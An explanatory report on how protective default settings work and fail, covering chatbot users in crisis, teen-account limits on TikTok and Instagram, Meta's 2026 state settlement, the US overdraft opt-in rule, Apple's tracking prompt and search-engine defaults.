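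If this account is right, the same person can keep defaults at first and resist them later. In the first week, a user with no interest in a companion keeps the product's original tone and memory settings, so a protective default applies to them. Each good experience then makes the user more likely to turn to the chatbot instead of a friend. After six months, the same user may search the menus for a warmer voice or fight to keep a particular model, as some people attached to GPT-4o did. Because of loss aversion, the most attached users would probably be the least likely to keep a protective default introduced at that point.

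None of these surveys, trials and company reports measured default effects in vulnerable chatbot users. To do so, researchers would need to randomly assign users different default settings and compare how often vulnerable users and others kept them.

### How many users are in crisis or emotionally reliant

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) still has the best estimates for a single product. It gives the share of active users who show certain signs in a given week. The table also converts these shares into numbers of people, using both the 800 million weekly users that Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported at the time and the 1.2 billion in October 2026.

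| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million users | Of 1.2 billion users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares haven't changed, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI has since described further safety work in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), but neither post contains new estimates. ChatGPT's default model has changed several times since October 2025, and a model that responds differently to distress could change how many people express distress.

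Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the shares would count them more than once. Together, the three groups make up at least 0.15% of weekly users, if one group contains the other two, and at most 0.37%, if nobody is in more than one group. With 1.2 billion users, that is between 1.8 and 4.4 million people.

The weekly figures are also a poor guide to how many people a default affects over a year, which matters because a setting chosen in January may still apply in December. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of attachment every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If entirely different users did so each week, it would be 52 times as large, or 7.8%. The true share must lie somewhere between the two.

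OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its estimates a lot. It has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and its detection system can still miss people whose messages never reveal their state of mind.

Surveys of emotional use report much larger numbers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites several. In nationally representative surveys of American adults, 16% said they had used AI for social companionship and 24% said they had used chatbots for mental health. An estimated 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. Among American teens, 13% reported using generative AI for emotional support in one survey, and 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship in another.

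The last two figures show how much the results depend on the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 16% of American teens had used chatbots for casual conversation, a much lower figure than for companionship, even though casual conversation sounds like the broader category. Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry*, based on a survey of nearly 3,000 teens, reports that roughly a third of teens in the United States and Brazil, and under a quarter in France, frequently use chatbots to roleplay, express feelings or socialise.

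Most of these people are not in danger. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort after a bad day belongs in the survey figures but not necessarily in OpenAI's 0.15%. Company data can also make emotional use look rarer than surveys do when it counts conversations rather than people. Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude as emotional, but someone who has one such conversation among a hundred others has still used Claude that way.

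The choice among these figures for v in the exposure formula depends on the purpose of the default. OpenAI's estimates are a reasonable starting point for a default meant to help people already in crisis. A default meant to prevent dependence has to reach a larger group, because some people who now use a chatbot for occasional comfort may come to rely on it, though nobody knows how many will.

### What a 95% stay rate can hide

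Suppose that a chatbot with 1,000,000 users has a companion character that is off by default, and that 95% of users leave it off for three months. The company might conclude that the default works. But the average combines two stay rates:

**s = (1 − v) × s_o + v × s_v**

Here s_v is the stay rate among vulnerable users and s_o is the rate among everyone else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, as in the earlier invented example, there are 20,000 of them. The 50,000 people who switched the companion on could include all 20,000 or none, so an average stay rate of 95% is compatible with any s_v from 0 to 100%.

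The average stay rate is 95% in every row of the next table. As in the earlier example, 10% of vulnerable users with the companion on have a worrying conversation, compared with 2% of those with it off.

| Stay rate, vulnerable users | Stay rate, everyone else | Vulnerable users with a worrying conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95.0% | 480 |
| 70% | 95.5% | 880 |
| 40% | 96.1% | 1,360 |
| 10% | 96.7% | 1,840 |

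If only 40% of vulnerable users keep the companion off, almost three times as many of them have a worrying conversation as would if they kept the default as often as the average user. They make up 2% of all users but 24% of those who switch the companion on. The opt-in default still helps, though much less. If the companion were on by default and 95% of vulnerable users left it on, 1,920 of them would have a worrying conversation. Making it opt-in would spare 1,440 of them if they kept the new default as often as everyone else, and 560 if only 40% did.

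A smaller group is even easier to miss. If 0.15% of users are emotionally attached, that is 1,500 people in a million. Suppose they all switch the companion on, while 95% of the others leave it off. Overall, 94.86% of users then keep the default, which a company would round to 95%.

The average can also hide a problem in the other direction when the findings of Mrkva and colleagues apply. Suppose the companion is on by default and 60% of all users leave it on, but 90% of vulnerable users do because they know less about the settings. Then 1,840 vulnerable users have a worrying conversation, while a calculation based on the average would give 1,360.

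A company could look for such gaps by checking whether users flagged by its safety systems keep the default as often as everyone else. False alarms would make the gap look smaller than it is. If half of the flagged users were not vulnerable and 96% of them kept the default, while only 40% of the vulnerable half did, the rate for the whole flagged group would be 68%. Applying that rate to all 20,000 vulnerable users would give an estimate of 912 worrying conversations instead of 1,360. The comparison also links people's settings to guesses about their mental health, which is a privacy risk.

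The company could survey a sample of the people who switched the companion on, which would avoid scanning everyone's chats. Of 500 such people, about 10 would be vulnerable if vulnerable users switched at the same rate as others, and about 120 if only 40% of vulnerable users had kept the default. The loneliest users might be more or less willing than others to answer, so the company would still have to check who had replied.

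## What happened when social media platforms changed their defaults?

Since 2023, social media companies have put several protective defaults on teenagers' accounts. Their effect depended on who could undo them and whether the protections worked. TikTok's daily time limit, which teenagers could get past by themselves, barely reduced the time they spent in the app. Younger teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen Instagram's restrictions, and nearly all of them have kept the restrictions, but outside testers found that many did not do what Instagram had announced. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, has now agreed to much firmer limits, but most are not due until early 2027.

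The table lists the main cases, starting with the default that is easiest to undo.

| Setting | Who it covers | What it takes to get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram's break reminder | Teenagers | A swipe |
| TikTok's 60-minute limit (2023) | Under-18s | A code that the teenager holds |
| Instagram Teen Accounts (2024) | Under-16s | A parent's permission |
| Two-hour limit on Instagram and Facebook (agreed in 2026) | Under-18s in participating US states | Permission from a parent who supervises the account |

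### A limit that teenagers could pass

In March 2023, TikTok announced that every account for users under 18 would have a default limit of 60 minutes a day. After 60 minutes, the app asked for a passcode. Teenagers knew the passcode and could enter it to keep watching.

TikTok's own tests found that its default 60-minute limit reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to Michigan Public's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024), an NPR report on redacted parts of a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. An enforced limit would have brought the average down to 60 minutes or less, a reduction of at least 48.5 minutes. The default achieved at most about 3% of that reduction.

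The figures come from TikTok's opponent in court, and the news report doesn't include how long the tests ran or who took part. A TikTok spokesman said the material "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, but he did not address the 1.5-minute figure in the reply that Michigan Public printed. In the same documents, a TikTok project manager said of the feature, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and gave the real aim as improving public trust through media coverage.

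The limit's design explains much of the result. Users could get past it and keep watching by typing a code, which took a few seconds. The request for the code also came after an hour of watching, when a user probably wants to continue. After a week or two, typing the code may become automatic.

A teenager could get past the limit every evening by typing the code, without changing the setting. If TikTok had reported only how many teenagers had the limit switched on, the default would have looked like a success.

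Instagram's break reminder was weaker still. According to Ortutay's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (2026), very few teenagers used the reminder when it was opt-in, and Meta made it the default for them in 2024. Teenagers could still swipe the notification away. It is also unclear how many of them saw it. Testers for Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, never received a prompt to turn on "Take a Break" and found no such option in the settings (*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, 2025). The two sources may be describing different notifications, because teen accounts also show a reminder after 60 minutes. The testers did find that reminder, which a teenager could snooze for the rest of the day.

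These cases are another reason to be careful with OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT's break reminders, which covers only the five minutes after a reminder. A teenager who stops can return half an hour later, and TikTok's tests would count that use because they measured the whole day.

### A lock that held

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and enrolled teenagers automatically. The accounts are private, have the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content, and mute notifications between 10 pm and 7 am. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings. Those aged 16 and 17 could change most of the original settings themselves unless a parent had turned on supervision. Meta later added a content setting modelled on 13+ film ratings, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission to leave it.

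Meta reports in *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds in the United States have kept Instagram's restrictions. That rate may be less remarkable than it looks, because 86% of automatically enrolled employees in Madrian and Shea's pension study stayed in the plan, even though they could leave without asking anyone.

In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested whether Instagram's safety features worked. They created accounts posing as teenagers, supervising parents and adult strangers, and left the teen accounts on default settings. They then tried to trigger 47 of the 53 features listed on Meta's website, once right after creating the accounts and again two weeks later. Fairplay reports that eight of the 47 (17%) worked as advertised, nine (19%) reduced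 harm but had notable limitations, and 30 (64%) were ineffective or no longer available.

All eight features meant to keep sensitive content away from teenagers were in the worst group. With the strictest content setting on, Instagram still recommended videos of graphic injuries, sexual descriptions and self-harm material to the test accounts. Instagram had announced it was blocking a hashtag connected with eating disorders, but when testers typed only part of it, the app suggested alternatives that led to similar content. Marking videos as "not interested" did not noticeably change what came next.

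The news report *Meta's safety features fail teens, child safety groups find* lists the parental approval requirement among the features that passed, along with the mode that silences notifications at night. Meta's 97% figure and the audit can therefore both be right, because the approval requirement kept teenagers in an account whose content filter often failed.

The 17% is a share of tools and doesn't measure how much harm was prevented. Meta's list consisted of announcements going back years, and the audit gave a discontinued reminder the same weight as the main content filter. Test accounts also follow a script, so they show what can reach a teenager but not how often it does. Fairplay was campaigning for a child safety law at the time, and Meta was lobbying against it. Meta said the report "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts to empower parents and protect teens", as quoted in the BBC's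 *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*. Still, a content filter that fails on a partly typed word is a specific defect that anyone with a test account could check.

A broader audit in 2026 suggests that the problem extends beyond Instagram. The Cybersafety Research Center, run by New York University and Northeastern University, spent seven months testing whether 86 features on four platforms worked as described and whether a child could realistically find and use them. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports that only 35 met both conditions. i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* gives failure rates of 73% on Snapchat, 66% on Instagram, 55% on YouTube and 50% on TikTok. The companies largely disputed the findings. The audit also failed features that worked but were hard to find, so its Instagram figure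 can't be compared with the 2025 one to tell whether the app got better or worse.

### Why 97% is not a measure of protection

When users need permission to leave a setting, the stay rate also includes those who wanted to leave but couldn't, such as teenagers whose parents refused or who never asked because their parents don't use Instagram. This isn't necessarily a problem for Meta, since the permission requirement is meant to keep the restrictions on for teenagers who want to leave. But the 97% stay rate can't show that teenagers accept the restrictions, or that they would keep them on a product that didn't require permission.

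The 97% figure also covers only teenagers whom Meta has placed in Teen Accounts. It excludes, for example, a 14-year-old who signed up with an adult's birth date and whom Meta's age checks missed. Meta uses AI to look for such users, but the figure doesn't measure how many it fails to find.

The largest gap is between how many teenagers kept the restrictions and how many were safe. *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It's Not Working* (Alter, 2025) reports on a 2025 survey of 13- to 15-year-olds by three advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action, the Heat Initiative and Design It for Us. Nearly 60% said they had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the previous six months. If 97% of those surveyed were in Teen Accounts with the restrictions intact, the teenagers who left are too few to explain this result. Assuming the true figure is 60%,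 even if all of the other 3% had a bad experience, so did at least 57 of every 97 who stayed, or about 59%.

This calculation assumes that the surveyed teenagers resemble Meta's teenage users, and some of those surveyed may have been using accounts with an adult's birthday. The survey also has no comparison with the old defaults. If 80% would have had such experiences under them, 60% would be a large improvement. Meta called the report "deeply subjective" and said that teenagers in Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, receive less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. Those are the right outcomes to measure, but the statement Alter quotes gives no figures for them. Because Meta introduced the accounts gradually, it could compare teenagers who received them earlier with similar teenagers who received them later, and publish the difference.

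### Controls that parents have to switch on

Optional parental controls stay off until a parent sets them up. On Instagram, a parent who turns on supervision can set a daily time limit, block the app during certain hours and see whom the teenager has messaged in the past week. Each of these might do more than a reminder, but only in families that use them. If a control cut late-night use by half and one family in ten switched it on, late-night use across all families would fall by 5%, assuming those teenagers' late-night use had been average.

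Parents who use the controls probably aren't typical. A parent has to know that the controls exist, connect an account to the child's and then stay attentive. If less informed parents keep the default more often, as the experiments by Mrkva and colleagues suggest, the children of confident, well-informed parents would get most of the extra protection.

Cayce Savage, a Meta whistleblower, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that the company develops safety features it knows are "inefficient and largely unused", according to Fairplay. Meta instead cites a survey it commissioned from Ipsos, in which 94% of American parents said Teen Accounts were helpful for parents. But approval is weak evidence of use, since many Americans who approved of organ donation had never signed a donor card.

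Supervision can also mislead the parents who do use it. When the testers linked a parent's account to a teenager's, the overview for parents did not indicate that Instagram had been recommending violent videos and self-harm material. A parent who checked it regularly could therefore conclude that the filter was working.

Low use of supervision has the opposite effect on a locked default. If no parent is connected to the account, nobody can approve a looser setting, so the restrictions stay. An inattentive family therefore gets whatever protection the locked default can provide, but none from an optional control. This difference matters because Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have reversed an earlier trend by moving away from protective defaults and towards tools such as parental controls, according to research summarised in LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*.

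### Meta's agreement with the states

In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit in which states accused it of designing its apps to hook children and misleading the public about the risks. Meta denies the allegations. Meta (2026) says it reached the agreement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Keller (2026) counts 51 in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, because Texas reached a separate deal.

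Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the main agreement on 26 August 2026, the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which cites the court order. Some news reports the next day still described approval as pending. The agreement took effect on 27 August and gave Meta six months to make many of the product changes, so there are no results yet for the central ones.

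The main default is a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook. When a teenager reaches it, scrolling stops until midnight. Only a supervising parent can approve a looser limit, and Meta must first ask that parent how long the change should last: today, a week, 30 days or until someone changes it back. An exception for a long train journey can therefore expire on its own. A second default blocks the apps from midnight to 6 am.

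Meta also has to close some ways around the limit. Time on linked accounts counts towards the same two hours, and Meta must look for unlinked accounts that belong to the same teenager. When a teenager reaches the limit on Instagram, the app must not suggest opening messages or moving to Facebook.

The two-hour limit would affect only the heavier users, and the heaviest are also the most likely to dismiss a reminder. If teenagers used Meta's apps as much as the TikTok figure of 107 minutes, the average user would not reach the limit, but a teenager who scrolls for five hours a day would lose three of them. Targeting the heaviest users makes sense if they are at most risk.

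Teenagers can still send direct messages after the two hours are up and during the night, which Meta says lets them keep in touch with friends and family. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the daily limit. The exemption for messages is reasonable for a teenager who needs a lift home, but the time limit therefore does little about unwanted contact. In the 2025 survey, nearly 60% of the teenagers who had received unwanted messages believed they came from adults. The agreement addresses that risk through separate restrictions on adults who look suspicious.

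Teenagers who reach a limit on one app can also "simply move to another", as Meta itself argues. If its competitors join, the agreement's terms would tighten to one hour per app and a night block from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta's announcement names TikTok and YouTube as the companies that have to join, but the terms described by PPC Land and the Alaska Department of Law also require Snapchat. The tighter limit would halve the allowance for someone who uses only Instagram, but someone who uses both of Meta's apps would still get two hours in total. The agreement also leaves AI chatbots out of its definition of new competitors, so the tighter terms could apply even if a chatbot that became popular with teenagers had not adopted the limits.

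TikTok made its own deal in September 2026, agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million. The payment could reach $300 million if 40 other attorneys general sign similar agreements, according to Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*. Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, reports that the terms include a two-hour daily limit, an overnight curfew and an end to the personalised "For You" page for teenagers in Alabama. Keller, who compared the two agreements, considers TikTok's product commitments weak overall compared with Meta's, although the agreements share some wording. TikTok's deal alone can't trigger Meta's tighter terms in Alabama, because YouTube and Snapchat would also have to be covered.

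All of Meta's new limits depend on knowing who is a teenager. The agreement caps the share of teenagers whom Meta may misclassify as adults. If Meta uses its own methods, the cap is 7% for 13- to 15-year-olds and 14% for 16- and 17-year-olds after one year, and 5% and 10% after two. If Meta just meets the 7% cap, and 97% of the 13- to 15-year-olds it identifies keep their restrictions, about 90% of the age group would have them (0.93 × 0.97). The other 10% probably includes many of the teenagers who tried hardest to avoid the restrictions.

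The agreement also sets a default for users whose age is uncertain. If Meta has not assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that person as a teenager, whatever birthday they gave. A user who refuses an additional check also gets a teen account. Some adults will get restricted accounts as a result, but they can prove their age to switch to an adult account, whereas a child wrongly given an adult account has little reason to report it.

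Béjar, who testified at the trial, called the settlement a "significant milestone" but objected that a time limit doesn't change the content. He compared the limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day. Ortutay also quotes his concern that teenagers may be distressed when the limit cuts them off, because the app's design leaves them wanting more.

### Feeds and autoplay

The agreement keeps the personalised feed, the most influential default on Instagram and Facebook, for everyone except those who ask for a change. Meta must offer teenagers a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. It must ask new teen users to choose between the feeds within ten days and then every 90 days, unless they turn off the reminders, and it may not preselect either option. This is close to a forced choice, but a teenager who never answers keeps the personalised feed. A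 supervising parent can set the chronological feed and lock it. Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, told Ortutay that the settlement should have turned recommendation algorithms off by default, which some legislators have tried to require by law.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that gives some idea of what a chronological default would do. The researchers recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, they replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a randomly chosen part of each sample. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil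 language on Facebook. Their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, did not change significantly.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence on time spent than a before-and-after comparison. It shows that changing what appears in the feed can reduce use without a time limit that users can bypass with a passcode. It also shows that the same default can reduce exposure to one kind of content and increase exposure to another. A ranking algorithm can demote untrustworthy posts as well as promote gripping ones, and a chronological feed does neither.

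The result is only suggestive for teenagers because the experiment studied adults during an election season and measured mainly political outcomes. It can't show whether a chronological feed would reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm content. That might depend on whom they follow. The change could help a lot if a teenager finds such material through recommendations, but one who already follows accounts about extreme dieting would still see those accounts' posts.

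An opt-in feed is also likely to reduce total use by less than the experiment did, even if each person who chooses it cuts back by the same amount. The researchers assigned people to the chronological feed whether or not they would have picked it, but under the agreement, a teenager who enjoys the recommendations and watches for hours has little reason to switch.

Autoplay, which starts the next video without a tap, also remains on unless a teenager or parent turns it off. The agreement does make it easier to turn off, since the switch must be clearly labelled and no more than three taps or swipes away. In 2025, by contrast, the testers had to go through 50 switches on ten screens to reduce Instagram's notifications. But evidence on what happens when autoplay is off by default is harder to find than evidence on feeds, and an optional switch won't provide much. Teenagers who turn autoplay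 off may already be trying to watch less, which could itself explain a fall in their viewing. To measure the effect of the default, Meta would have to turn autoplay off for a random group of teenagers, compare their viewing time with that of other teenagers, and count how many turn it back on.

Meta did accept a locked default for like counts. In 2025, a teenager who wanted to hide the number of likes had to publish each post and then hide the count in that post's settings. Under the agreement, Meta must hide likes and reactions from teenagers on everyone's posts, and only a supervising parent can make them visible again.

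## What happens when a company profits from the opposite setting?

A protective default is weakest when the company running the product earns money from people who turn it off. In 2010, US regulators required banks to get customers' consent before providing a costly kind of overdraft. About five in six accounts did not opt in, but nearly half of the customers who overdrew most often did, after banks campaigned hard to persuade them. Apple's 2021 default against tracking by apps held much better, even though it cost app companies money, because Apple controlled both the data and the question users saw. An AI company usually sets the default, designs the screen where users can change it, and profits when they do.

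### Why some defaults slip

TikTok earns more when teenagers watch for longer, and it gave them a time limit they could get past in seconds. Ten years earlier, in *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis had warned lawmakers against relying on defaults that companies have a reason to undermine. She argued that lawmakers had drawn too broad a lesson from automatic enrolment in pension plans. Employers and pension providers generally gain when more employees join, so nobody in regular contact with the employees tries to persuade them to opt out.

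According to Willis, people are likely to opt out of a default set by law under four conditions: a company opposes the default strongly enough to spend money fighting it, the company can reach people while they are choosing, the choice is confusing, and people have no firm preference. Confusion and weak preferences normally make a default stronger, but they also make people easier to persuade. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, call the result "uninformed opt-out". When it takes effort to learn about the options, people may leave a default without understanding what they have agreed to.

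Willis also cites an experiment on annuities in which the default had little or no effect. Participants could reject it easily and at no cost, had no time to get used to it, and had no reason to read it as advice. A default seems to get most of its strength from circumstances like these, and the company controls many of them in a bank branch or an app.

### The overdraft rule

Willis's main case is the bank overdraft. A customer with too little money in the account pays by debit card, the bank lets the payment through, and then it charges a fee. Before 2010, most US banks did this without asking first. In a 2006 government study of banks, the median card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid the money after a week, that is equivalent to annual interest of about 7,000%:

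**(27 ÷ 20) × (365 ÷ 7) × 100 ≈ 7,039%**

Most customers never paid these fees. The 14% who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of them.

The new rule barred banks from charging for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had signed up for the service. The regulators cited pension research as evidence that most people would keep the default. They expected banks to resist, so they required banks to get each customer's active consent, explain the fees in a separate notice, and offer the same account terms to customers who declined.

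The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, later collected data from a group of large banks. The table uses figures from the CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) and groups accounts by how many overdrafts and bounced payments they had in the first half of 2010. The last two columns show how average fees per account changed in the second half of that year, when the rule took effect.

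| Overdrafts and bounced payments | Share of accounts | Signed up by December 2010 | Change in fees, not signed up | Change in fees, signed up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | – | – |
| 1–3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | −$20 | +$28 |
| 4–10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | −$114 | +$6 |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | −$453 | −$107 |

Overall, about 85% of accounts kept the default, but the rate was 89% among customers who had not overdrawn and only 55% among those who overdrew most. This is a real case of an average stay rate hiding a gap between groups, as in the invented companion example.

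The CFPB's figures support a milder verdict than Willis's conclusion that the default had "dramatically failed" to help frequent overdrafters. More than half of the heaviest overdrafters stayed without the cover, and their fees fell by $453 per account in six months. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because some of them had just had an unusually bad half-year. The CFPB compared them with the heavy overdrafters who signed up and put the net saving at $347. Even this may be too high, because people who expected to overdraw again may have been more likely to sign up. Still, the default probably saved a lot of money for many of the people it was meant to help, although nearly half of them signed up for the cover.

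Wanting overdraft cover probably does not explain all of the sign-ups, although someone who is short of cash may be glad that their card still works at a petrol station. In survey results from 2012, over 75% of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. Over half of those who had paid a fee on a card payment or cash withdrawal did not believe they had ever signed up. Sign-up rates also varied widely between banks. At the two banks with the highest rates, 66% of the heaviest overdrafters signed up, compared with 16% at the two with the lowest. Their customers may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain a fourfold gap.

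### How banks moved people off the default

People usually keep a default because switching takes effort, the default looks like advice, and they dislike losses. Banks found ways to weaken each of these reasons or turn it into a reason to switch.

Banks made signing up for overdraft cover almost effortless, with stamped reply cards and a button on the cash machine. Some customers could not reach their online accounts until they had clicked yes or no. New customers often had to tick one of two boxes, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. Of accounts opened in 2011, 22% had the cover, compared with 16% of all accounts. Customers who said no still received offers, and in one survey almost half of those who had signed up said they did so at least partly to end the marketing.

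The regulators had let banks ask existing customers to sign up before the rule took effect, while those customers still had the cover, so banks could present signing up as a way to avoid losing it. One employee said nearly everyone agreed when told it would "keep their account exactly the way it is now". Some banks also told customers that most people preferred to have the service.

Many customers misunderstood what they were getting. Nearly two-thirds of those who signed up said one reason was to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule did not affect. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but no such fee existed.

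The most detailed account of one bank's methods is in the CFPB's 2017 lawsuit against TCF National Bank. TCF had estimated that the rule put about $182 million of its annual revenue at risk. According to the complaint, TCF's tests showed that customers were more likely to sign up when they received less information. Sign-ups more than doubled when the question appeared alongside terms that customers had to accept to open an account, so TCF put it straight after those terms. Managers of larger branches could earn up to $7,000 in bonuses for sign-ups. By mid-2014, about 66% of TCF's customers had the cover, more than three times the rate at other banks.

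These were allegations, and the case ended in a settlement. TCF agreed to pay customers $25 million, and the CFPB (2018) sought a penalty of $5 million. The two sums total about a sixth of the revenue TCF had feared losing in a single year.

A bank has most reason to call heavy overdrafters, the people the default was supposed to protect. As a rough calculation, if signing up makes such a customer pay $347 more over six months, the bank gains about $58 a month. Suppose a sales call costs $10 and one customer in ten agrees. Each sign-up then costs the bank $100, which it earns back in less than two months. The same call to someone who never overdraws would earn almost nothing.

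Credit card companies faced a similar opt-in rule for fees on spending over the card's limit, but they hardly fought it. Other rules limited those fees to one a month and capped each at $35 or the amount overspent, whichever was less. The caps removed most of the profit, and Willis reports that most card companies decided the remaining income was not worth the cost of persuading people to opt in.

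### Apple's control over tracking

App companies had a strong reason to oppose App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced in April 2021. Until then, an app could read an iPhone's advertising identifier unless the user had turned this off in the settings. Advertisers use the identifier to follow a person from one company's app to another's. Under the new rule, an app had to ask the user first, which made tracking opt-in.

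*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) analysed billions of ad displays in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of ads on Apple devices that companies could link to the identifier fell from 73% to 18%. This drop of 55 percentage points is larger than the 37-point effect of automatic enrolment in Madrian and Shea's pension study. Ads for trackable users sold for 51% more, and Kraft and colleagues estimate that app publishers lost 21% of their advertising revenue from Apple users.

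The default held because app companies could do little to undermine it. Apple shares the identifier only if the user agrees, so ignoring the prompt or never seeing it has the same result as refusing. Every app has to use Apple's prompt, which shows "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow" on the same screen. App companies can choose when to show the prompt and describe what the data is for. They can't ask users under 18 at all, and they can't ask anyone again after a refusal, whereas banks could keep calling.

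Microsoft had made an earlier attempt to block tracking by default. In 2012, it announced that its next web browser would tell websites not to track the user. Advertising companies replied that they would ignore the instruction. They could do so because the browser only sent a request, whereas Apple could withhold the identifier.

The 18% also counts people whom an app never asked and people who had blocked all such requests, so it is not the share who agree when asked. IT Brief UK reported in 2025 that AppsFlyer, which measures advertising for app companies, put the average opt-in rate at just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany. Some companies may have found other ways to follow users. Kraft and colleagues cite a study of 1,759 British apps by Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in which the share with access to the identifier fell from 50.8% to 24.7%. But many of the apps could still collect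 other details about the device, which can be enough to recognise it.

Apple's control over the prompt created a different problem, because Apple also sells personalised ads and used a differently designed prompt for its own. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain to see one of the two prompts. Agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt Apple required of other companies than with the one it used for itself. A survey can't reproduce the moment when someone is trying to open a game, but the random assignment makes it likely that the design caused the difference.

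In August 2026, Germany's competition authority bound Apple for seven years to its commitments to change the prompt. Apple will remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and app companies will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, according to PPC Land (2026). In a statement carried by Euronext, Apple maintains that the existing prompt is clear and effective. EPIC, an American privacy group, had defended the prompt and accused European competition authorities of threatening to roll back privacy protections. Apple has four months from receiving the decision, dated 13 August, to make the changes, so there is no evidence yet on how Germans respond to a neutral version. Even if it raised agreement by the full 12.4 points, tracking would probably still be much rarer than when users had to opt out.

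### When the company writes the question

Websites that ask for consent to tracking cookies design their own banners, so they have far more freedom than app companies do on an iPhone. Kraft and colleagues summarise two experiments on how much the design matters. Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the position, options and wording of the banner on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors. Between 67% and 83% of those who responded agreed to cookies, but the share who responded ranged from 4% to 42%.

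Multiplying the lowest figures together, and then the highest, suggests that between 3% and 35% of all visitors actively agreed. Most visitors ignored the banner, so how the site treats people who don't answer could affect more of them than any change in the wording. A site that treats silence as consent can track nearly everyone, while one that treats it as refusal has a strong incentive to make the banner hard to ignore.

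Nouwens and colleagues (2020) had 40 Americans respond to eight consent banner designs. Participants agreed 55% of the time overall, but 77% of the time when the banner had no button for refusing immediately. With so few participants, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, leaving out the button makes refusing harder, because the user has to open a second screen to say no.

### When people only know one option

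Search engines show how much a default can be worth to a company. In 2024, a US district court ruled that Google was a monopolist that had behaved anticompetitively. According to the ruling, Google spent $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites the ruling as background to an experiment that used a browser extension to track the searches of 2,354 desktop users for up to two months after the first survey.

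One group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Microsoft's Bing. Another group could earn $10 by making Bing the default for two days, and 81% accepted. The researchers gave them no further instructions or payments, and anyone could switch back to Google. Of those who had switched, 66% were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months. In the final survey, 38% of those who stayed with Bing said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

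The two results are consistent if most people had never thought much about Bing. A forced choice removed the default but didn't show people what the other search engine was like. In a third group, 58% of Google users accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks. When the researchers then asked these people to choose a search engine without payment, 33% kept Bing.

Allcott and colleagues used their results to model several policies. A choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points, but many people would be stuck with a search engine they liked much less, at an average cost of the equivalent of $73 per person per year. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. These are predictions from a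 model, and the participants were better educated and richer than the average American.

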